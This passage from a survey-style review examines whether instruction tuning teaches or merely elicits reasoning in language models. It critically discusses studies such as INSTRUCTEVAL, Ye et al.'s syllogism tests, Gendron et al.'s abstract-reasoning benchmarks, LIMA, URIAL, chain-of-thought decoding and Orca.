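The type of tuning data can even determine whether the largest model improves. In a brief experiment, Touvron and colleagues tuned LLaMA-65B by the method Google had used for Flan-PaLM, and its five-example MMLU score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. Tülu's mixture lowered the same model's score on this test from 63.3% to 60.8%. This supports the view in INSTRUCTEVAL that data matters, at least on a test of mostly factual knowledge. The evidence is weaker for reasoning, because the biggest gains in both studies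 came on tests whose training questions were in the tuning data (DROP in INSTRUCTEVAL and GSM8K in the Tülu study). On BBH, which was in neither study's tuning data, no dataset or mixture raised LLaMA-13B's score by more than 4 points when it wrote out its reasoning steps, while untuned LLaMA-2-13B scored 9.6 points higher than untuned LLaMA-13B.

### Code in the tuning data

If code in pretraining helps models to reason, code in the tuning data might too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this on six families of base models in *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models Reasoning* (2025). They took the first exchange from each of 45,742 ShareGPT conversations, and GPT-3.5 labelled 10,196 of these exchanges as code, 1,481 as mathematics and the rest as other. The researchers dropped the mathematics and built three training sets of equal size, with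 0%, 50% and 100% code.

They tested the tuned models without examples on 12 tasks. Four involve manipulating symbols, such as joining the last letters of several names, four involve logic, and four are sets of arithmetic word problems that include GSM8K. GPT-3.5 extracted the answers, which should reduce the effect of format. These are the average scores over all 12 tasks:

| Base model | No code | Half code | All code |
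|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 26.7 | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.0 | 43.9 | 52.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 42.2 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 22.3 | 23.7 | 30.0 |

Every model's average score was higher with code, but the effect varied by task. For LLaMA-2-13B, the score on joining first letters rose from 29.1% with no code to 54.7% with all code, while GSM8K fell from 28.1% to 22.1%, a loss of about 3.6 standard errors on the full test. LLaMA-13B's GSM8K score fell from 13.0% to 10.6%, which is less certain. Both models scored lower on all four arithmetic tests with all code than with none. Wang and colleagues had likewise found no benefit on GSM8K or BBH when they tuned LLaMA-13B on coding exercises alone.

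Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that tuning on code improves reasoning in general, not just programming. Among questions that the code-tuned model got right and the model tuned without code got wrong, 81% of the correct answers for LLaMA-13B and 91% for LLaMA-2-13B were in ordinary prose, so the models weren't simply writing programs to solve everything. But the count leaves out questions that went from right to wrong, which were the majority on arithmetic. The study also has no scores for the untuned base models, so it shows that tuning on code worked better than tuning on other conversations for some tasks, but not that either improved on the base model.

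The choice of base model made more difference here than the choice of data. Without code in the training data, the six models' averages ranged from 22.3% to 42.2%, while the best code mixture raised them by 1.5 to 10.3 points. All three training sets came from ShareGPT, so they differ far less than Wang and colleagues' 12 datasets did. Newer pretraining did not guarantee a high score. Gemma-7B, a Google model from 2024, scored below LLaMA-7B after both were trained on the same conversations without code. The tuning settings may have suited Gemma-7B badly, in which case part of the apparent difference between base models comes from how well the tuning worked.

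## 2023: open and commercial models on logic and abstract reasoning

To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to find the steps, carry them out and put the answer where the grader expects it, and tuning could affect any of these. Two studies from 2023 used narrower tests. In one, the model was given the reasoning steps and only had to state the conclusion. In the other, it had to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Both studies compared some or all of OPT, LLaMA and their tuned versions with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

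### Syllogisms with the steps supplied

*Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) tested 31 models on syllogisms, short arguments from two premises to a conclusion. In the main task, one premise gives an athlete's sport, the other gives the sport in which some action happens, and the question is whether the athlete could plausibly have done it. The prompt starts with three worked examples. In one, the soccer player Santi Cazorla scores a touchdown, and the answer is no because touchdowns happen in American football.

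For the final item, the prompt included both premises and stopped after "So the answer is". The researchers took whichever of "yes" and "no" had the higher probability. The model therefore didn't have to find the steps or write anything in a particular format.

Every item had four versions:

| Version | Premises | Examples ask about | Final question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Raisel Iglesias plays baseball, and getting out at first happens in baseball | "plausible" | Is it plausible that he was safe at first? | yes |
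| Fictional | Harrison Bullock plays turboglide, and getting out at first happens in turboglide | "plausible" | Is it plausible that he was safe at first? | yes |
| Negated | as above | "implausible" | Is it implausible that he was safe at first? | no |
| Negated at the end only | as above | "plausible" | Is it implausible that he was safe at first? | no |

A model can answer the factual version using what it learned about baseball in training. Turboglide is an invented sport, so in the other versions the model can rely only on the premises. In about half the items the two sports differ, which reverses the right answer. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with ten pairs of words, such as "reasonable" and "unreasonable", and averaged the scores. They also built a similar task about occupations and a smaller one about which of two animals is heavier.

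On the factual sports items, BLOOM, LLaMA-65B and GPT-4 all scored at least 99%. On the fictional ones, LLaMA-65B scored 89.0% and GPT-4 only 56.7%. The share of "no" answers shows that LLaMA-65B, an untuned model, was not that much better at logic than GPT-4, the strongest commercial model of the time.

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy, $n$ the share of items on which it answered "no", and $p$ the share on which "no" is right. The "no" answers consist of the correct ones on the "no" items and the wrong ones on the "yes" items, so the accuracy on each kind of item is

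$$R_{\text{yes}} = \frac{a - n + 1 - p}{2(1-p)}, \qquad R_{\text{no}} = \frac{a + n - 1 + p}{2p}$$

For the fictional sports items $p$ is 0.505, which gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy | "No" answers | Right on "yes" items | Right on "no" items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 89.0% | 39.5% | 100% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 56.7% | 93.8% | 13% | 100% |
| BLOOM | 89.2% | 61.3% | 78% | 100% |
| BLOOMZ | 50.5% | 100.0% | 0% | 100% |
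| LLaMA-7B | 63.6% | 86.9% | 26% | 100% |
| Alpaca-7B | 83.3% | 67.0% | 66% | 100% |

GPT-4 rejected every sentence in which the sports didn't match, but also seven of every eight in which they did. A likely reason is that a sentence about an invented sport sounds implausible, and the three examples, all about real athletes, don't correct this impression.

Two further results support the explanation that LLaMA-65B's large lead came from how the two models interpreted the question. When the question and the examples all used the negated word, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 92.3%. It called only about 15% of the matching sentences implausible, although it had denied that 87% of them were plausible. When Ye and colleagues replaced the real athletes in the examples with fictional ones, GPT-4 averaged 99.8% on the plain fictional questions about sports and occupations, and LLaMA-65B averaged 100.0%.

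In the last version, where only the final question has the negated word, GPT-4 was the only model above chance. It scored 66.6% on sports, 75.7% on occupations and 77.8% on weights. The sports score varied widely between word pairs, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points.

Accuracy alone is particularly misleading here. LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% on sports and LLaMA-30B scored 4.9%, but LLaMA-7B answered "no" to every question. LLaMA-30B split its answers almost equally between "yes" and "no" and was wrong 95% of the time. This is possible only if it distinguished matching sports from mismatched ones but ignored the prefix and answered as if the question had said "plausible".

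Ye and colleagues count this as a failure to handle negation. The failure is partly excusable, because the prompt they print for this version opens with an instruction to decide whether a sentence is "plausible or not" and then gives three questions about plausibility. A model that followed the instruction and the examples would get nearly every item wrong.

### Base and tuned models on the same syllogisms

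The study includes five useful pairs of base and tuned models. These are their accuracies before and after tuning:

| Base and tuned model | Fictional, sports | Fictional, occupations | Negated, sports | Negated, occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, BLOOMZ | 89.2 → 50.5 | 94.1 → 55.7 | 50.5 → 49.4 | 53.8 → 45.0 |
| OPT-30B, OPT-IML-30B | 51.4 → 83.3 | 54.1 → 75.1 | 47.8 → 52.2 | 38.6 → 20.4 |
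| LLaMA-7B, Alpaca-7B | 63.6 → 83.3 | 59.7 → 83.4 | 58.6 → 48.6 | 53.2 → 39.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B | 63.6 → 93.0 | 59.7 → 64.4 | 58.6 → 58.5 | 53.2 → 53.8 |
| LLaMA-13B, Vicuna-13B | 77.1 → 77.3 | 72.0 → 72.5 | 50.7 → 83.4 | 91.1 → 74.0 |

Instruction tuning raised some scores and lowered others. BLOOMZ and OPT-IML were both tuned mainly on existing datasets rewritten as instructions, yet BLOOMZ lost about 39 points on the fictional sports items and OPT-IML gained 32. Alpaca gained about 20 points on the fictional items but lost 10 or more on the negated ones.

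Most of these changes involve a preference for one answer. OPT-30B answered "no" to 99.4% of the fictional sports questions, and tuning reduced this to 66.1%. BLOOM could tell the two kinds of item apart, but BLOOMZ answered "no" to all of them. On the negated sports items, BLOOM and BLOOMZ had almost the same accuracy, although BLOOM always answered "yes" and BLOOMZ almost always answered "no".

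Vicuna-13B's results follow the same pattern. Its 33-point advantage over LLaMA-13B on negated sports items arose because LLaMA answered "no" 95% of the time, while Vicuna was right on about 83% of both the "yes" and the "no" items. On negated occupation items, LLaMA did well on both kinds. Vicuna got all the "yes" items right but only 44% of the "no" items, because it tended to call statements about invented occupations implausible.

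If tuning had made the models better or worse at logic, the differences should remain when the examples change. With fictional entities in the examples, LLaMA-7B averaged 85.1% on the plain fictional questions about sports and occupations, and Alpaca averaged 89.5%, a lead of 4 points compared with 22 when the examples were about real people. Vicuna-13B scored 93.7%, slightly below LLaMA-13B's 95.3%. BLOOMZ recovered to 76.0% but was still 18 points behind BLOOM, so the new examples removed only about half of its deficit.

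The order of the three examples, two with the answer "yes" and one with "no", also affects the scores. When Ye and colleagues put the "no" example second, as in the main test, LLaMA-13B averaged 74.3% on a smaller set of fictional items. It scored 54.0% with the "no" example first and 86.6% with it last. Vicuna-13B scored 75.1%, 68.2% and 79.9% in the same three orders, so it was about level with its base model, 14 points ahead and 7 points behind, respectively. Ye and colleagues describe their findings as consistent across orders, which is fair for the general weakness on negated questions but not for the comparison between Vicuna and LLaMA. Vicuna's scores varied less with the order, which is a benefit of tuning even if its logic was no better.

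### Finding a hidden rule from examples

*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could infer a rule from only inputs and outputs, rather than draw a conclusion from given premises as in a syllogism.

The list-function tasks are the easiest to follow. In one, the prompt shows that [4, 7, 6, 9, 0] becomes [4, 8, 6, 9, 0] and [2, 3, 9, 5] becomes [2, 8, 9, 5], along with two more pairs, and the model must work out what [0, 3, 1] becomes. The rule is to replace the second number with 8, so the answer is [0, 8, 1]. GPT-4 got this right when asked to explain its steps. GPT-3.5 gave the rule as adding one to the second number, which contradicts the change from 3 to 8, and answered [0, 4, 1].

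In the pointer tasks, the first number in a list gives the position of the answer among the others, counting from zero. The ARC tasks, from François Chollet's Abstract Reasoning Challenge, show pairs of coloured grids that the researchers converted to arrays of numbers. In one, the solver has to mirror a pattern and attach the reflection to the original. These are some of the 2023 scores, in per cent:

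| Model | List functions | Pointer tasks | ARC grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.2 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.8 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA-30B | 8.8 | 17.2 | 0.6 |
| Alpaca-7B | 18.8 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| Alpaca-LoRA-7B | 14.4 | 15.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.3 | 12.4 | 3.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 40.4 | 22.8 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4 | 51.4 | 17.7 | 11.9 |

LLaMA-7B solved 3 of the 250 list problems, and Alpaca solved 47. Gendron and colleagues noticed that LLaMA often continued the prompt with its own examples, which did not fit the rule, instead of trying to answer the question. Alpaca followed the instructions more faithfully but still missed most of the patterns. They conclude that Alpaca learned the task and the answer format from instruction tuning, but that the tuning gave little help with solving the problems.

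Gendron and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable, but it implies more about the base model than they say. A list counts as correct only if both its format and its numbers are right. If Alpaca's tuning taught it only to answer, then LLaMA-7B could already have found the rule in several dozen problems on which it scored zero. Some of Alpaca's 47 correct answers may also be luck. On one problem, when asked for a program instead of an answer, Alpaca wrote one that returned the list unchanged, which happened to be correct for the test case.

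The pointer tasks support the first half of their conclusion. The answer is a single digit, so random guessing would score about 10%. LLaMA-7B's 6.0% therefore suggests that much of its output was unusable. Untuned LLaMA-13B scored slightly higher than both Alpaca and GPT-4, but with only 250 problems, the differences could be due to chance. None of these models showed much ability to identify the rule.

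The ARC scores provide almost no evidence about the effect of tuning. LLaMA-7B and Alpaca each solved about 4 of 419 tasks, but the prompts averaged nearly 1,600 words, mostly numbers, and LLaMA can process only 2,048 tokens. Gendron and colleagues also limited the open models' answers to 128 tokens. An 8-by-8 grid, with 64 numbers plus commas and brackets, would already reach this limit. Neither model could have given a complete answer to a task with a larger grid, regardless of its reasoning ability.

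Asking the models to write out their steps did not help much either. On list functions, it lowered GPT-4's score from 51.4% to 47.6% and Alpaca-LoRA's from 14.4% to 8.4%. Gendron and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understood the task but failed to recognise the pattern. That interpretation fits GPT-4 better than Alpaca-LoRA, which in the paper's examples produced more lists when asked for an explanation.

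### The reply: what counts as an abstract reasoner?

Gendron and colleagues also trained a model on one kind of puzzle. They converted Raven's matrices, a long-established intelligence test, into descriptions of eight images with eight options for the ninth. LLaMA-2-7B scored 13.5%, about the level of guessing. After LoRA tuning on about 9,000 puzzles with one shape per image, it scored 97.7% on new puzzles of the same kind, but 55.7% on puzzles with four shapes per image and 53.6% on puzzles with one shape inside another. The researchers concluded that the model had trouble combining rules in new ways, though both lower scores are more than four times what guessing would give.

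Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, accepted that untuned performance is poor but questioned what it shows. They trained only the embedding layer of LLaMA-2-7B, which converts each token into numbers for the rest of the network to process and holds about 2% of the model's parameters. After this training on the task, the model did about as well as one tuned throughout with LoRA, and it nearly solved the text version of the Raven puzzles and another set about which objects switch on a light. ARC scores stayed low, which Yun and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's complexity and its long prompts, three-quarters of which exceed 2,000 tokens.

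They argue that the frozen layers must already be able to do most of the required processing and needed only suitable input. They compare the model with an older kind of AI program built on a database and rules of logic. Most people would call that program's rules abstract and its operations reasoning, but nobody would expect it to work on a database in a different format. On this view, a failure without any adaptation is weak evidence about whether a system can reason abstractly.

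Their own follow-up experiment limits this argument. They trained the embedding layer on one-shape Raven puzzles, then briefly trained it further on the harder layouts. With only 80 examples of a new layout, it came close to the results of direct training on all 8,000. The benefit was nearly as large when they shuffled the answers in the first stage, which left no logic to learn, so most of what carried over was familiarity with the words in the descriptions rather than an abstract skill.

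The two groups disagree mainly about what counts as abstract reasoning. Gendron and colleagues want a system that finds a new rule from a handful of examples, and training on thousands of puzzles that share a few rules doesn't test this. Yun and colleagues think that adapting well to a new task is itself a mark of intelligence. They also concede that a trained embedding layer might do some of the task's processing, in which case the frozen layers contribute less to the result. Still, their result shows that a base model can score much lower than a tuned one even when it already has most of the mechanisms needed for a high score.

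In their reply, Yun and colleagues also repeated the original test of LLaMA-2-7B. They got 26.4% on list functions, where Gendron and colleagues had reported 10.8%, and 21.8% on the pointer tasks instead of zero. They attribute both differences to the program that extracts answers from the output. The 16-point difference on list functions is nearly as large as Alpaca's gain over LLaMA. The two tests may have used different models, because Yun and colleagues label theirs as the chat-tuned version and Gendron and colleagues call theirs simply LLaMA-2-7B. If Gendron and colleagues used the base model, some of the difference comes from tuning.

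### How far ahead were the commercial models?

GPT-4 scored 51.4% on list functions and Alpaca scored 18.8%, a gap consistent with other results from 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (2023) collected difficult tests of multi-step reasoning and found that scores rose clearly with model size. In May 2023, only Anthropic's Claude-v1.3 and Google's PaLM-2 were comparable with GPT-4, and the open models were behind.

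The most useful comparison in *Chain-of-Thought Hub* is between LLaMA-65B and code-davinci-002, the OpenAI model from which the GPT-3.5 series descends. Because the two performed about equally, *Chain-of-Thought Hub* infers that further development of LLaMA, such as RLHF, could bring it close to GPT-3.5-Turbo. This attributes most of the gap between an open base model and a commercial chat model to tuning, which is plausible when the two base models perform equally. But it assumes that RLHF was what improved OpenAI's model at reasoning, and the small open experiments of that spring give little support for this. StableVicuna, which other developers made by training Vicuna further with RLHF, scored only 0.4 points higher than Vicuna on BBH.

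The chat model also scored lower in comparisons within the GPT-3.5 series. According to Gendron and colleagues, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo share an underlying model, but OpenAI optimised the first for completing text and the second for chat. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse on all the open-ended tasks, scoring 15.3% on list functions compared with 40.4% for text-davinci-003. Ye and colleagues found a similar difference on fictional sports syllogisms, where text-davinci-003 scored 81.6% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 59.8%.

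The evidence that chat tuning damaged the model's reasoning is weak. On the syllogisms, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the same strong preference for "no" as GPT-4, and its average rose to 90.5% when the examples were fictional. On the list functions, Gendron and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 the whole prompt as one text, but gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the instructions and examples in a system message and the question separately. The chat model also tended to add unrequested explanations.

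A later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 41.6% on list functions, slightly above text-davinci-003. GPT-4-Turbo scored 26.8%, about half the original GPT-4's score. Updates to a product could therefore raise or lower its score by as much as the difference between a base model and a tuned one.

It is harder to say how much of GPT-4's lead came from tuning. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained the model to predict the next token and then fine-tuned it with RLHF. The company withheld the model's size, data, computation and training method, citing competition and safety. Ye and colleagues and Gendron and colleagues both tested only the fine-tuned model, so their results can show that GPT-4 was better than LLaMA or Alpaca at a task, but not how much of the advantage came from a better base model and how much from better tuning.

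### ARC in 2026

GPT-4's 11.9% on the ARC grids is now only of historical interest, because the ARC Prize foundation has since replaced the original puzzles twice. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* classes the first version and ARC-AGI-2 as tests of passive problem-solving. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts a system into interactive environments that it has to work out as it goes, without being given the rules or the goal.

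Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in the foundation's 2026 competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to a puzzle while solving it. Such a system is closer to the kind of reasoner Yun and colleagues describe than to a fixed model that answers without preparation.

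ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and controls what it can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%, also with a special setup.

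OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how such a difference can arise. OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and the software condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. GPT-6 Astra's scores differed by 37 points between harnesses with no change to the model's parameters, about twice as many points as Alpaca's tuning had added to LLaMA-7B's score on list functions.

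## 2023–2024: whether tuning teaches reasoning or brings it out

Alpaca's gain on list functions did not show whether it had become better at finding rules or only better at giving an answer. From 2023 on, researchers debated the same question about instruction tuning in general.

On the teaching view, a tuned model can solve problems that its base model could not solve with any prompt. On the elicitation view, the base model can already solve them, and tuning makes it do so without worked examples or special instructions in the prompt.

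A base model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a correct solution to anything. A usable test of whether it can solve a problem therefore sets a limit, such as a prompt of a few hundred words or 100 attempts, and measures whether the model does better than guessing within it.

If tuning mainly elicits ability, a good prompt should bring the base model close to the tuned one. A few tuning examples should also be enough, and their subject should not matter much. If tuning teaches, the tuned model should solve problems the base model cannot solve within the budget, and scores should keep rising with more examples after the model has learned the answer format. Some results fit both views. Training that raises the chance of a correct solution from 2% to 60% elicits something the base model could occasionally do, but it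 looks like teaching to a user who asks each question once.

### LIMA and its 1,000 examples

The best-known statement of the elicitation view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (their word for instruction tuning and RLHF) teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that, if this is true, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

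*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* used supervised fine-tuning on LLaMA-65B with 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. The researchers took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from converted datasets, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The selection was strict. For example, a Stack Exchange answer needed a score of at least 10, had to be between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and could not be written in the first person.

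Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA-65B tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

These results concern style and general helpfulness. The requests included parenting advice and recipes, and the workers judged which answer they preferred, not whether a solution was correct. Gudibande and colleagues had found that crowd workers often missed errors in well-presented technical answers. If tuning teaches only format, a small dataset should satisfy users, but it could also satisfy them if tuning can teach other things, so these results don't show which is true.

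### Comparing models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a tuned model answer a request, taking its most probable token at each step. At every position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

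Over 1,000 requests, the tuned model's token ranked first for the base model at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Lower-ranked tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", which open a reply, qualify it or introduce a warning. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about its size. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues found similar patterns in three pairs of models, including one with a later version of Vicuna.

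They take this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The result is good evidence that both models draw on the same factual knowledge, but weaker evidence about reasoning, because the base model always continues from text that the tuned model has written. After "4 × 24 =", almost any model will produce 96. The hard part is deciding to multiply 4 by 24, and that decision may depend on one or two tokens. If 7.8% of tokens fall outside the base model's top three, a 100-token solution has about eight such tokens, enough to change the method.

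A single word can affect both the style of an answer and its reasoning. A model that begins with "We" may work through the steps before it reaches an answer, but if it begins with a number, it has already given its answer.

### Examples in the prompt instead of tuning

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models without tuning. Their prompt, called URIAL, has general instructions and three fixed examples, 1,011 tokens in total. One example lists types of renewable energy, one is a role-play about a detective, and one responds to a request for help with torturing a friend. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. These are the averages from 2023:

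| Base model | Untuned, simple template | Untuned, URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

For Llama-2-7B, the URIAL prompt closed about nine-tenths of the gap. But both the untuned models with URIAL and the open tuned models did worse than OpenAI's models in mathematics and coding. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for those subjects.

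Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) later reported less favourable results for URIAL in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, which tested it on MT-Bench with nine base models. Each model's tuned version had a higher average score than the base model with URIAL, by 0.1 points out of 10 for Llama-2-70B and 2.5 for GPT-4. Much of the difference came from follow-up questions, which URIAL's examples do not include. On these, GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 and the tuned GPT-4 scored 9.03.

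Zhao and colleagues also found that the examples accounted for only part of URIAL's performance. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token and penalized repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions, against 7.00 with URIAL. Removing the questions from the three examples hardly changed the score (6.94), but replacing the answers with ones from unrelated categories lowered it to 4.13. The examples seem mainly to have shown the model what a good answer looks like, so this evidence too is mostly about style.

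Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, applied the argument to harder tasks, including some that only large models had seemed able to do. According to *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025), Lu and colleagues found that base models could not do complex tasks that need more than memory unless the prompt had examples from which to pick up the task (in-context learning). They argued that tuned models' abilities do not go far beyond what base models can do with such examples. They think models extrapolate from what they have read rather than only reciting it.

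Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested this view by tuning 90 models, based on LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on 37 of the FLAN tasks. They compared each tuned model, given no examples, to its base model, given examples. In one variation, a tuned model wrote the examples and the base model used them to answer, which separates working out what a task requires from doing it. Across tasks, the scores of tuned and base models were significantly correlated, and the researchers conclude that pretraining limits both kinds of model.

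A correlation between base and tuned scores is weak support for that conclusion. Suppose a base model scores 10%, 30% and 50% on three tasks and tuning adds 30 points to each. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even though tuning has doubled the average. Bigoulaeva and colleagues had a good reason not to compare the scores directly, since the tuned models had trained on far more examples than fit in a prompt. But their result shows only that the same tasks stay relatively hard after tuning, which is compatible with the view that tuning teaches reasoning.

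### Chain-of-thought decoding

Examples in a prompt can teach a method as well as elicit one. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, therefore removed them and changed only how the software picks tokens. They gave the model "Q:", the question and "A:", and then followed four steps:

1. Take the ten most probable first tokens of the answer.
2. Start a separate answer with each one, and continue it greedily, which means always taking the most probable next token.
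3. Find the final answer in each text. For arithmetic this is usually the last number.
4. Calculate the model's confidence in each final answer and choose the answer with the highest.

If the final answer has $m$ tokens, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the two most probable tokens at its position $t$, the confidence is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

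One GSM8K problem asks for the price of 16 glasses that cost $5 each, when every second glass costs 60% of that. Eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 come to $64. Google's base model PaLM-2 Large, decoded greedily, immediately answered $60, and three of the other first tokens also led to $60. When the response began with "We", the tenth most probable first token, the model calculated that 16 glasses at full price cost $80, subtracted 40% of the full price of eight glasses, or $16, and got $64.

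Suppose that in a direct answer of 60, the model gives "6" a probability of 0.33 and its runner-up 0.28, then gives "0" 0.450 and its runner-up 0.384. The differences are 0.050 and 0.066, and their average, 0.058, is the confidence score. If the worked answer of 64 gives "6" 0.996 against 0.003 and "4" 0.997 against 0.002, its confidence is 0.994. These probabilities are made up, but Wang and Zhou report confidences of 0.058 and 0.994 for two of the answers. A simple vote among the five answers they list would choose 60 by four to one, but adding up the confidences for each answer favors 64, with 0.994 against 0.177 for 60.

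The table shows the effect on Mistral-7B, in per cent. MultiArith is a set of arithmetic word problems, and the year task is to determine whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

| Test | Base, greedy | Base, new decoding | Tuned, greedy | Tuned, new decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| MultiArith | 14.3 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 66.5 |
| Even or odd year | 35.0 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

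With the new decoding method, the base PaLM-2 Large rose from 34.8% to 63.2% on GSM8K, closing 86% of the gap to its instruction-tuned version, which scored 67.8%. The method required no examples, training or access to the correct answers. Having ten attempts does not explain the gain, because an ordinary vote over ten random samples raised Mistral-7B only to 12.9%. Simply telling the base PaLM-2 Large to reason step by step raised its score to 75.1%, above the tuned model's. For school arithmetic, these results are the best evidence from the period that a base model could already solve many problems it seemed to fail.

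The method helped much less on problems that needed more steps. In one task, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people may or may not have flipped it. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The method raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 53% to 57% with three. On nested arithmetic, the model often calculated from left to right instead of following the order of operations. Wang and Zhou found that correct steps usually appeared when a solution took one or two steps, but rarely when it took three or more. They write that worked examples in the prompt play more of a "teaching" role on these longer tasks. Their study therefore supports elicitation only for the kinds of problems that are common in pretraining text.

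Choosing the right text from the ten also depends on how the answer is located. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) instead added "So the answer is:" and measured the model's confidence in what it wrote next. Accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith often fell back towards the greedy score. The correct solution may still have been among the ten, but the confidence score no longer identified it.

### Training on explanations: Orca and LogiCoT

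If tuning can teach reasoning, explanations should be better training data than short answers. In 2023, Microsoft researchers made Orca by tuning LLaMA-13B on 5 million requests from the Flan collection. They added one of 16 system messages to each request. Many of the messages asked for an explanation or justification, and a few told the model to think step by step. Orca trained first on ChatGPT's answers to all 5 million requests, then on GPT-4's answers to 1 million of them.

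On the multiple-choice questions of BBH, with no examples in the prompt, Orca averaged 49.7% and Vicuna-13B 23.3%. ChatGPT scored 48.9%. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| BBH tasks | Guessing | Vicuna-13B | Orca-13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks with two options (average) | 50 | 42.3 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| Working out the order of seven objects | 14 | 1.2 | 36.0 | 39.6 |
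| Tracking seven objects as people swap them | 14 | 5.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 |

Vicuna scored below chance on all eight two-option tasks, and it scored 1.2% on ordering seven objects, where guessing would give about 14%. Poor reasoning alone would not usually produce scores this low. The grader took the first capital letter in the output as the answer, and *Orca* notes that Vicuna often ignored the required format. In INSTRUCTEVAL, which put three examples in the prompt, Vicuna-13B scored the same on BBH as its base model. Much of Orca's 26-point lead over Vicuna therefore probably comes from following the answer format rather than from better reasoning.

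Orca scored well above chance on ordering objects, which takes several deductions, but no better than chance on tracking them. The BBH results don't include a score for untuned LLaMA-13B, so we can't tell from them how much of this ability came from tuning. The grading rule also gave Orca little chance to use the explained reasoning it had trained on, because a model that explained its reasoning before naming an option would usually get no marks.

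Orca's results count against the idea that a small dataset is enough. On AGIEval, a collection of admission and professional exams, a version trained only on 1 million GPT-4 answers averaged 37.2%. Training first on 5 million ChatGPT answers raised the average to 41.7%. However, Orca's lead over Vicuna on these exams came largely from reading. Orca scored 76.7% to Vicuna's 44.2% on SAT English, but 32.3% to 28.6% on SAT mathematics.

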